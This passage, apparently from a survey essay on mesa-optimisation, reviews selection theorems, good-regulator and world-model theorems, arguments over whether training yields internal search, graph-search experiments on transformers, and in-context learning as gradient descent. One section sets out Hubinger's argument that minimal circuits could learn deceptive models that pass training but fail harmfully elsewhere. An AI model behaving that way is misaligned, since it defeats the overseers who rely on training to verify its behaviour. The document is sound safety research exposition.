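The answer also depends on how loosely we define "search" and "world model". Garrabrant discussed the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp may not plan, but evolution selected among many ancestral wasps for routines that worked. Garrabrant wanted a definition general enough to include evolution. If any process that yields information about outcomes counts as search, and anything that carries information about the world counts as a world model, the conjecture becomes easy to defend but no longer distinguishes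 a wasp that plans from one that inherited a useful routine.

### An attempt to state the problem precisely

In 2022, the researcher John Wentworth restated the problem as a search for what he calls a selection theorem. Such a theorem describes which internal structures remain when we keep only the systems that behave in a certain way. His version concerns systems that steer far-away parts of the world.

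In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) describes his team's attempt to formalise this question mathematically. They run every policy in a class through every environment in another class for a fixed time, score each policy on its overall performance, and discard those that score too low. Their working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model that is updated with new observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to select among those outcomes.

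The environments have to vary, or a simple trick will pass the filter. If every environment is a maze without loops, a policy that keeps to the left wall always reaches the end without a map or plan. Every successful policy also has a lookup table that behaves identically, so Altair adds a second filter that limits the length of a policy's description. A table is in some sense the longest description of a behaviour, so a strict limit excludes it. A compressed version might still pass, but it would be a different program, whose structure would be the way it compresses the table.

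The hoped-for theorem would give a function f such that every policy satisfies

agent structure ≥ f(running time, shortfall from ideal performance, description length)

Ideally, f would rise towards its maximum as the running time grows and the shortfall and length limit shrink. No ten-line program performs well everywhere, so Altair lets the limit shrink only to the length of some policy that is an agent. With a theorem like this, a developer could calculate the minimum agent structure a network must have from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did.

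Nobody has proved such a theorem. Altair says that the team doesn't even have a conjecture yet, because "agent structure" and several other terms in the inequality are undefined. He also allows that some policies may approach perfect performance without agent structure. The wall-following policy shows why this is a serious possibility. It is very short, so a length limit wouldn't exclude it, and the theorem therefore depends on whether the environments vary enough to defeat every trick of that kind.

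### Consistent choices

Several theorems derive something about an agent from its behaviour. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns an agent that chooses between gambles with known probabilities. They assumed that the agent can rank any two gambles, that its rankings are never circular, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing the same third gamble into two options doesn't reverse the agent's preference between them. It follows that we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

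For example, give coffee a utility of 1 and no drink a utility of 0. If a customer is indifferent between getting tea for certain and a 70% chance of coffee, tea has a utility of 0.7. This number summarises the customer's choices, but the customer need not have calculated it. A table that listed the same choices would have the same utilities. The theorem therefore shows that consistent choices look like maximising expected utility, but not how the agent makes them.

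The statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its choices, so the agent seems to have a world model too. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that these probabilities need not reflect anything the agent has learned about its real environment. One may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks every action at random. Richens and colleagues add that current AI systems don't satisfy the rationality axioms.

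### Good regulators

A second tradition starts from success at control. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it controls, part for part. They concluded that regulating a system requires making a model of it.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator receives information about a system and acts, and the action and the system together produce an output. A good regulator makes the output as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator follows a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret that policy, which assigns an action to each state of the system, as a model of the system.

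But the list may have the same action on every line. Suppose the regulator's job is to keep a room at a constant level of darkness, and it has a blackout curtain. Keeping the curtain closed works in sunshine, cloud and rain. The regulator is as successful and simple as possible, but an observer couldn't learn anything about the weather from its actions. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has ever seen on a mathematics paper, because readers expect to be able to reconstruct a system from a model of it. The theorem also requires the regulator to be simple, so it doesn't cover every good regulator, despite its title. A needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without corresponding to the system.

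Harwood (2024) reports in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* that people still dispute whether the 1970 paper shows what it claims. His *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version for the more realistic case of a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. The curtain still minimises the entropy of the output in this version, because it darkens the room however little information the regulator has about the weather. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also return to the 1970 claim in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, partly because artificial life researchers have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

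### Recovering a world model from a policy

The curtain succeeds because its task is easy. More recent theorems concern what an agent must contain if it does well at many tasks. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Suppose an open door and a wet floor always occur together in a warehouse. A robot that works only under the usual conditions doesn't need to know whether the open door lets in the rain or somebody opens the door to dry the floor. If the managers bolt the door shut, the robot does need to know, because the floor will stay dry only in the first case.

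Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It sees the state exactly and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent must satisfy a regret condition for every goal up to that depth:

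P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The condition applies only to the agent's results, regardless of how it was built or trained.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a push opens a door 70% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this figure wants to learn it from the choices of a robot that always acts optimally. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then have the door open more than r times in ten pushes. The first turn commits the robot to one of the two, and the observer repeats the test for each r from 0 to 10.

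| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | The robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left at r = 7. This happens only if the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, so the observer now knows roughly how often it opens without having watched it. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70, and the range would narrow to 69.4% to 70.4%.

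A robot that makes mistakes may switch a little early or late, which blurs the estimate. For a transition with true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that meets the condition for deep enough goals must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. It may contain almost no information about rare events, however, because if p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is nearly 0.005, about five times p.

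Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which rarely perform equally well on all goals, though the environment was tiny.

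A second theorem shows that this result does not extend to short-sighted agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its next action, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from its policy. Such an agent must pick whichever of two doors is more likely to open, and it would make the same choice whether the chances were 70% and 60% or 90% and 20%.

### What a recoverable world model leaves out

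Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". In the door example, a robot could pass all eleven tests with eleven stored answers, "right" for r from 0 to 6 and "left" for r from 7 to 10, plus a fixed routine for walking back to the door and pushing it. The observer could work out that the door opens about 70% of the time from where the answers switch from "right" to "left", and that switch point is the robot's world model in the theorem's sense. But the robot never computes the 70% figure or compares one plan with another.

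The theorem makes no assumptions about mechanism, so it applies to such a robot as well as to a planner. This generality is useful because the theorem holds even for networks nobody understands, but it also means we can't use the theorem to tell a planner from a list.

The result doesn't establish a represented goal either. In the procedure, the observer gives the robot a goal and watches how it responds. Richens and colleagues describe their result as using an agent's policy and its goal to identify its world model, so the goal is an input. The result therefore doesn't show whether the robot has a criterion of its own, such as a mesa-objective, that it would pursue if nobody gave it a goal or might pursue instead of the one it received.

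### Theorems of 2026

Four papers from the first half of 2026 extend the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random and to see its surroundings imperfectly. The failure rate δ must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives can fail only half the time without revealing anything.

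Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. We can offer the robot a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the 70% door, it chooses three successes in a row (a 34% chance) over one failure (30%), but one failure over four successes in a row (24%). These two choices alone place the probability between 68% and 72%.

Cifuentes's proof for imperfect observation illustrates how little planning the theorem needs. It uses an optimal policy that moves entirely at random after its first action. Random wandering eventually brings the agent back to the door as often as the goal requires, and the delay doesn't matter because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes says the only "reasoning" comes at the first step, when the agent picks the more likely alternative. He adds that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and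 that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closest to a claim about what is inside an agent. He replaces the requirement that the agent do well at every goal with one that it do well on average, and he treats goals as bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. If an event has an 80% chance, an agent that bets against it a fraction w of the time loses 0.75w of its best possible success rate. An agent that loses at most 3% on such bets must bet the right way at least 96% of the time.

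From this he derives a need for memory. Suppose two corridors look identical to the robot, and turning left reveals the loading bay 80% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. A robot whose memory is the same in both corridors has to bet the same way in both, so on average it loses at least 37.5% of the success it could have had. If it loses less than that, its internal state must differ between the corridors. This result is about more than the robot's policy, because it specifies which histories the memory must distinguish.

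This doesn't show how the agent uses the distinction. Nayebi counts any internal mechanism that suffices to determine the probabilities as a predictive world model, so a single stored marker for "first corridor" or "second corridor" could meet the requirement here. He also proves limits on what an observer can recover. An agent makes the same even-odds bet on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%, so to tell these apart the observer must let the agent choose between betting on the event and betting on lotteries with various known chances. Even perfect knowledge of what each action tends to cause doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

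The other two papers qualify the idea that a capable agent has a model of its whole environment. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that competence across a range of tasks implies a partial world model with a bounded error. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that the regret condition can't hold at every depth for a deterministic policy that considers only the current state and the goal and is not optimal. For any failure rate below 100%, there is some goal deep enough for such a policy to do worse. Shortfalls compound over a long task. An agent that does 99% as well as the best policy at each of 100 independent stages succeeds only 37% as often overall.

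Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. For the 70% door, with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 11, their bound on the error is 0.08, compared with 0.22 in the earlier theorem. But their basic algorithm checks the estimate against the true probability, so it can confirm that an agent has part of its world right only if someone already knows that probability and supplies it as an input.

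### Could size close the gap?

All of these papers replace strong assumptions about competence with weaker or more realistic ones. But none limits how long the agent's program is or how much it computes, so the agent could always be using a list of stored answers. Altair's unfinished work could help here.

The door robot needed only eleven answers because the proof uses only a few goals. An agent that is competent at every goal up to a given depth faces far more. Cifuentes estimates that the number of goals of depth n grows like 2 to the power of 2^(n × states × actions). For a world with two states and two actions, that gives 65,536 goals at depth 1 and about 10⁷⁷ at depth 2. No physical agent could store that many separate answers, so it would have to work them out from something more compact. Searching with a world model is one way to do that.

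The robot could also pass the door tests by storing the number 0.7, multiplying it by one more than the number of pushes, and turning left whenever r + 1 is greater than the result. This short formula replaces the whole list and works for other numbers of pushes, with at most rare errors near the switching point. It uses a world model, since 0.7 is the door's probability, but it doesn't search through plans. A proof that competence implies internal search would have to show that no program of a given length can cover enough goals with shortcuts like this one.

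## Does training favour networks that search?

Even if competence doesn't guarantee an internal search, training might still tend to produce one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that it would under some conditions, because search works well on varied tasks and a short search procedure can replace a complicated policy. They also gave reasons why it might not. Other researchers have since disputed the argument, and to find out what networks learn, some have trained them on puzzles that call for search.

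### The 2019 argument

A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network trained on that game doesn't need to search. Hubinger and colleagues think harder tasks are different. Like Yudkowsky, they measure optimisation in bits, and they assume that each level of performance requires a minimum number of bits, because worse policies have to be ruled out. The base optimiser can rule them out in advance by tuning the network's heuristics (its rules of thumb), or the network can rule out some of them by searching each time it acts.

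In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Hubinger and colleagues expected the base optimiser to do most of the optimisation in many systems of the time, since developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Chess, Go and shogi were exceptions. The best programs for these games combined learned heuristics with a search that programmers had written. They thought a network without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

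They suggest that search is useful in these games because each position can lead to many others and most positions are new. Heuristics have to work in every situation the network might meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. They compare this with evolution, which tuned the behaviour of plants directly and had to keep it simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never faced.

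The compression argument starts from the tendency of base optimisers to favour simple models. For a maze with 10,000 junctions and two exits from each, a list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, but a program that tries a passage and backs out of dead ends takes only a few lines. If training selects for short descriptions, training on one maze could produce a network that solves every maze. The argument applies only to tasks with some structure, since a classifier that has to learn random labels has nothing to compress.

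### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn the argument about variety into a small model. An environment consists of N different instances, such as N kinds of maze. The base optimiser has P bits of optimisation power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The finished network applies x bits of its own by searching whenever it meets an instance, and it costs the base optimiser f(x) bits to build a network that can do this. The base optimiser spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning heuristics, and has to divide them among the N instances. The best amount of search is therefore

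x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

The first term is the tuning each instance receives, and the second is the search, which the network can apply in full to any instance.

If P = 1,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², the total rises with x as long as 2x/N is less than 1, so the best x is N/2.

| Number of instances, N | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total with search | Total without search |
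|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |

With 10 instances, search adds only 2.5 bits to the total, and nearly all of the optimisation is still tuning. With 50, search provides most of it. (The pattern stops at about N = 63, where building the search uses up all 1,000 bits.)

This result depends on the assumption that every instance requires a completely distinct policy, so that nothing except search transfers between instances. A heuristic tuned for one maze is then useless in the others, but the search procedure works in all of them, and the base optimiser has to find it only once.

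Suppose instead that a tenth of the tuning helps in every instance, as a rule like "don't drive into shelves" would help a robot in every warehouse. With N = 50, each instance benefits from 11.8% of the tuning instead of 2%. The best x falls from 25 to about 4, and search raises the total only from 118 to 120 bits. However many instances we add, the best x never exceeds 5. Varied training therefore favours search only to the extent that the variety stops heuristics from working across instances. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", including that the amount of tuning needed to build a search doesn't depend on N.

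### Obstacles to learning a search

The toy model also assumes that the base optimiser finds the best x. But gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and an incomplete search procedure may be useless. For example, a network that generates routes but can't yet compare them may do no better than one that guesses. Hubinger and colleagues say that a mesa-optimiser must therefore be reachable as well as good, meaning that a path of nearly continuous improvement must lead to it.

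A network also has limited computation for each output, which caps x. In the case of 50 instances, if there is room for only 5 bits of search, the total is 24.5 bits, compared with 32.5 at the best x. Networks that can store intermediate results and return to them have more room for search. The pressure towards compression may also be weaker than it was in evolution, because gradient descent sets every parameter directly, while evolution had to specify a brain indirectly through DNA.

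A penalty on running time should work against search, because it favours networks for which the base optimiser has done more of the work in advance. This led Hubinger and colleagues to conjecture that the smallest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimiser, and neither can the one with the fewest layers. If they are right, developers might avoid mesa-optimisers by penalising computation heavily.

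Hubinger, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, later argued against relying on such a penalty. He calls a model deceptive if it does well in training but would fail harmfully elsewhere. Suppose the smallest circuit that can solve a set of tasks, such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples", has to do some machine learning on the spot, and that for one of the tasks this learning produces a deceptive model. If we combine all the tasks into one, the smallest circuit for the combined task still has to learn a model each time, and in that one case it learns a deceptive model. This can happen because the penalty limits the size of the circuit but doesn't make the circuit's own search favour small models.

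A commenter doubts that the smallest circuit would learn anything as it runs, since it could contain the results of the learning instead. Hubinger replies that storing results takes more space as the number of problems grows, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, he would be surprised if anything found the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter accepts that a plain lookup table would do worse than a learning procedure but still expects direct heuristics to do better. Another commenter points out that the proof never uses the premise about search, or any property of deception. So the proof shows how a problem with many tasks carries over to a single task, but we still need a separate reason to think that the smallest circuit for any realistic task would search.

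### Vendrov and Wentworth

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejects the compression argument. In that argument, a simple program means a short one, but the usual measure of shortness, Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but a list of ten items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting it takes millions of shuffles on average.

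Human programmers like short programs because they take less time to write. Gradient descent works within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov imagines a network with 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answers within those limits, and a shorter program brings little or no benefit. Comparing candidates uses computation that is then unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov concludes that search is much less likely than people commonly believe, though he doesn't claim to know what gradient descent produces instead.

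He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where no shortcut exists and searching therefore wastes little. He also limits his claim to the kind of search Demski calls selection, so training could still favour a control process, including one that represents a target and steers towards it.

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (2022) replies that search is any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He agrees that generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones is too wasteful, but thinks this is the wrong picture of search. A person planning a shopping trip looks for a gap in their calendar and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be at that time, without listing possible trips.

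On Wentworth's account, two features make such a process efficient enough for training to find. A searcher can generate heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and we can use its length to decide which passages to try first. A searcher can also reuse the same procedure on parts of a problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route to Sacramento and then one from there to Seattle. A procedure that accepts any goal is therefore useful even if the network has only one final goal.

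Vendrov commented that the point about generating heuristics had made him think learned search substantially more likely than before, despite the computation it requires. But he thought the point about reuse applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same parameters repeatedly. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, instead pass each input once through a fixed series of layers.

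Vendrov still rejects the compression argument. Wentworth holds that when a policy needs fewer parameters, more of them are free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov thinks training favours small parameter values, not short programs. If GPT-3 had a short description, he says, people should have been able to shrink it ten- or a hundredfold, but performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Another researcher, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that parameters could be free in combination without any single one being removable, and that he had some mathematics linking small values to a kind of simplicity. Vendrov said he would change his view if the two were equivalent.

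Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov objects that Wentworth's definition seems to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method that solves systems of linear equations without comparing any candidates. Wentworth answers that search must handle a broad range of problems, which excludes specialised methods. But a sufficiently general solver could satisfy his definition without comparing candidates, and it would then not be an optimiser under the 2019 definition. *Searching for Search* (2022) concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is" and that we know very little about which algorithms to expect in neural networks. *Institutional AI* still cites the low Kolmogorov complexity of mesa-optimisers as a reason to expect them.

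### Training transformers on graph search

Arguments of this kind can't settle what gradient descent finds, but experiments can help, at least for small networks. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) gave transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered points, with a start and a goal, and had them output the next point on a route to the goal. The look-ahead of a problem is the number of steps the network must search to identify the correct next point.

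Researchers trained a tiny six-layer network on 883 million generated graph problems with up to 41 points. Randomly generated graphs rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on longer look-aheads, even ones it had met in training. The researchers then designed balanced data in which every look-ahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A network trained on this data solved nearly all new problems of every type. Another, trained only on look-aheads up to 12, could handle look-aheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

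To find out how the network did it, Saparov and colleagues changed its internal signals and inputs one at a time and recorded which changes affected the result. They used these records to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 problems, and found the same method in almost all of them. For each point, the network stores the set of other points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is two steps from point 1, and point 5 is two steps from point 3, the network can record that point 5 is four steps from point 1. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer. They didn't find this method in an untrained network.

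I would call this an internal search. The network explores many routes at once rather than in turn, but it then picks the next point by whether that point leads to the goal. It is also the kind of search Wentworth describes, since one can give it any goal. But the goal comes with each problem, so the experiment doesn't show that training leaves a network with a goal of its own.

The method was hard to learn on larger graphs. For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 networks from different random starting points, and the proportion that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not learn the task more reliably. Letting the networks write out the steps of their search didn't remove the difficulty either.

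### Easy problems first

Later work helps to explain why the training data matters so much. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the related task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this exactly if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. Training graphs within this limit push the parameters towards the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it push them towards a crude heuristic based on how many connections each point has. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

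This complicates the claim that demanding tasks favour search. If a network has too few layers to solve its training problems by an exact method, harder problems can make it more likely to learn a heuristic.

The usual way of training language models creates another obstacle. In a star graph, several arms of equal length lead out from a centre, and the network must find the arm that ends at the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because after that there is only one way to go. In standard training, the network sees the correct route so far and predicts the next point, so it can get every later step right without learning how to choose the first. Researchers reported in 2024 that transformers trained this way failed the task completely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks also trained to predict their own next internal state solved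 close to 100% of the star graphs in every size tested.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, points out that Saparov's team didn't use star graphs to test transformers that read only what comes before each position, as chatbots do. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, ran that test. They trained each network on star graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the correct first step, so the network couldn't build up from easier problems. They also didn't let it write down intermediate steps.

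| Network | Greatest depth at which it beat chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given only examples in its prompt | 7 steps |

These figures are generous, because a network needed only to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't get it past three steps.

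The large models could carry out longer searches than they could discover in training. When Xu and colleagues trained models directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing. But models trained on five steps could solve problems of up to eight without more training. This fits the earlier success with balanced data, where easy problems appeared alongside hard ones and a network could extend a short search by repeating the same operation. We would also expect this result if reachability is the main obstacle, since a network gets no reward for completing four steps out of six.

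A network has a much easier task when it is allowed to write down its steps. In Xu and colleagues' control experiment, models that learned to write out the route backwards from the goal solved 20-step problems after only 20 parameter updates. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, also studies search that unfolds over many outputs. It analyses training that starts with trees one level deep and moves on to two levels once the network succeeds often enough. The network learns depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before backing up, and it also succeeds on much deeper trees.

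In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen examples and apply it to new graphs. They also show that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead before each move, which is 33 steps for eight layers. But their proof about learning covers only the two-layer network, and the look-ahead result shows only that suitable parameters exist. The small transformer in Xu and colleagues' experiment also had eight layers, though it differed in width and other details, and gradient descent never trained it to look four steps ahead.

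## Is learning from examples in the prompt a form of internal optimisation?

Language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a large model will usually give the French translation, although none of its parameters change as it processes the prompt. This is learning by Mitchell's definition, since performance on the task improves with experience. Gradient descent also turns examples into better predictions, so perhaps a trained network contains an optimiser that nobody wrote, which runs something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

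*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) made this easier to study by replacing language with numbers. Each prompt pairs lists of 20 numbers with answers that follow a hidden linear rule, then ends with a new list for the network to answer. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples. A trained transformer did nearly as well as least-squares regression. With 20 examples, just enough to determine the rule, least squares made no error and the transformer's error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006, though many procedures could produce the same accuracy.

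### A gradient step in an attention layer

A transformer combines information from different positions in its input through an operation called attention. Each position has a key and a value, and the position receiving the information has a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a weight, then adds up the values in proportion to their weights. Before adding the values, most transformers apply a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Linear attention leaves this function out.

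With suitable parameters, a linear attention layer makes exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). The simplest case is a model with one weight, ŷ = wx, and a loss equal to half the sum of the squared errors on the examples in the prompt:

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this loss is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at 0, one step of size η gives

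w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

For a query q, the updated model predicts

w₁q = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢq)

The right-hand side is linear attention, with the inputs xᵢ as keys, the answers yᵢ as values and η as a constant multiplier. The layer can compute it without calculating w₁.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size is 0.1. One step of gradient descent from a weight of 0 gives w₁ = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. Attention multiplies the query by the keys 1 and 2 to get the weights 3 and 6, then computes 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3, the same prediction. The rule y = 2x fits both examples and gives 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to 6.

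A second layer can take a second step. The first layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new predictions, 1 and 2, from the answers, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The second layer computes 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 and adds it to the first prediction to make 4.5. Gradient descent would get the same result by raising w to 1.5.

Softmax attention with the same keys, values and query would put 95% of the weight on the second example and return about 3.9, close to that example's answer of 4. This is a form of retrieval, much like the nearest-neighbours method, and retrieval is the main rival explanation of in-context learning.

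### What trained networks compute

The derivation shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a constant stream of new regression tasks. After a simple rescaling, the trained parameters matched the constructed ones so closely that averaging the two sets gave a layer that worked just as well. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on data of this kind, a layer with the lowest possible training loss implements one step of gradient descent.

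They also tested the layer on unfamiliar data. A step size that suits small inputs is too large for big ones. With the examples (5, 10) and (10, 20), a step of 0.1 takes w from 0 to 25, far beyond the correct value of 2. The trained layer got worse on larger inputs in the same way as gradient descent with a fixed step size. I find this more persuasive than the layer's successes, because few of the many methods that give the right answers would also make these mistakes.

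Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which makes the error fall faster.

In all of these experiments, training directly rewarded in-context regression. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is also how language models learn. The items were lists of numbers. Each sequence had its own random rule for generating each item from the one before, so memorising one rule would not help. The researchers hypothesised that the network fits a linear rule to the sequence so far and applies it to the latest item.

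To do this, the network first has to pair each item with its predecessor, so that the pairs can serve as examples. Probes could recover the previous item from the first layer's output, which showed that the network had made these pairs. Given items that were already paired, a single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of several parallel attention operations in a layer) with 16 and lose almost no accuracy.

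The evidence for complete transformers, with softmax and the other usual components, is less direct. Probes could predict the next item better from later layers, as we would expect if each layer improved the fit. As sequences got longer, the errors of networks with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy and not for resemblance to the network. But a probe shows only that information is present, and different procedures can produce similar error curves. There is also evidence against retrieval, which depends on softmax. When the items had enough dimensions, replacing any softmax layer after the first with a linear one reduced accuracy only slightly.

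Other researchers think that transformers learn something faster than gradient descent. In the one-weight example, the least-squares answer is w = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ Σxᵢ², or 10 ÷ 5. With many weights, the division becomes the inversion of a matrix, which is the hard part. Newton's method starts from a guess m at the inverse, here 1/5, and repeatedly replaces it with 2m − 5m². If m starts at 0.1, the predictions for the query 3 compare as follows:

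| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the correct answer, so a half becomes a quarter, then a sixteenth, then a 256th. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that the predictions of successive transformer layers closely followed Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that there are also transformer parameters that implement Newton's method for logistic regression, which predicts categories.

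This matters less for internal optimisation than it may seem. The 2023 algorithm from von Oswald's team also approximates a matrix inverse layer by layer, and all these methods reduce the same squared error in linear regression.

### Do real language models do this?

The networks in these experiments were small and weren't trained on text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argue that the results don't carry over to language models. They distinguish the claim that some setting of a transformer's parameters makes it run gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such a setting. They find no good evidence for the second claim.

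The first objection is that the constructed parameters are very different from those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zeros, whereas the real matrices have far fewer. The construction also builds the number of examples into a fixed parameter, although real prompts vary in length. The language model GPT-J kept roughly the same in-context ability over a stretch of training in which its parameters kept changing.

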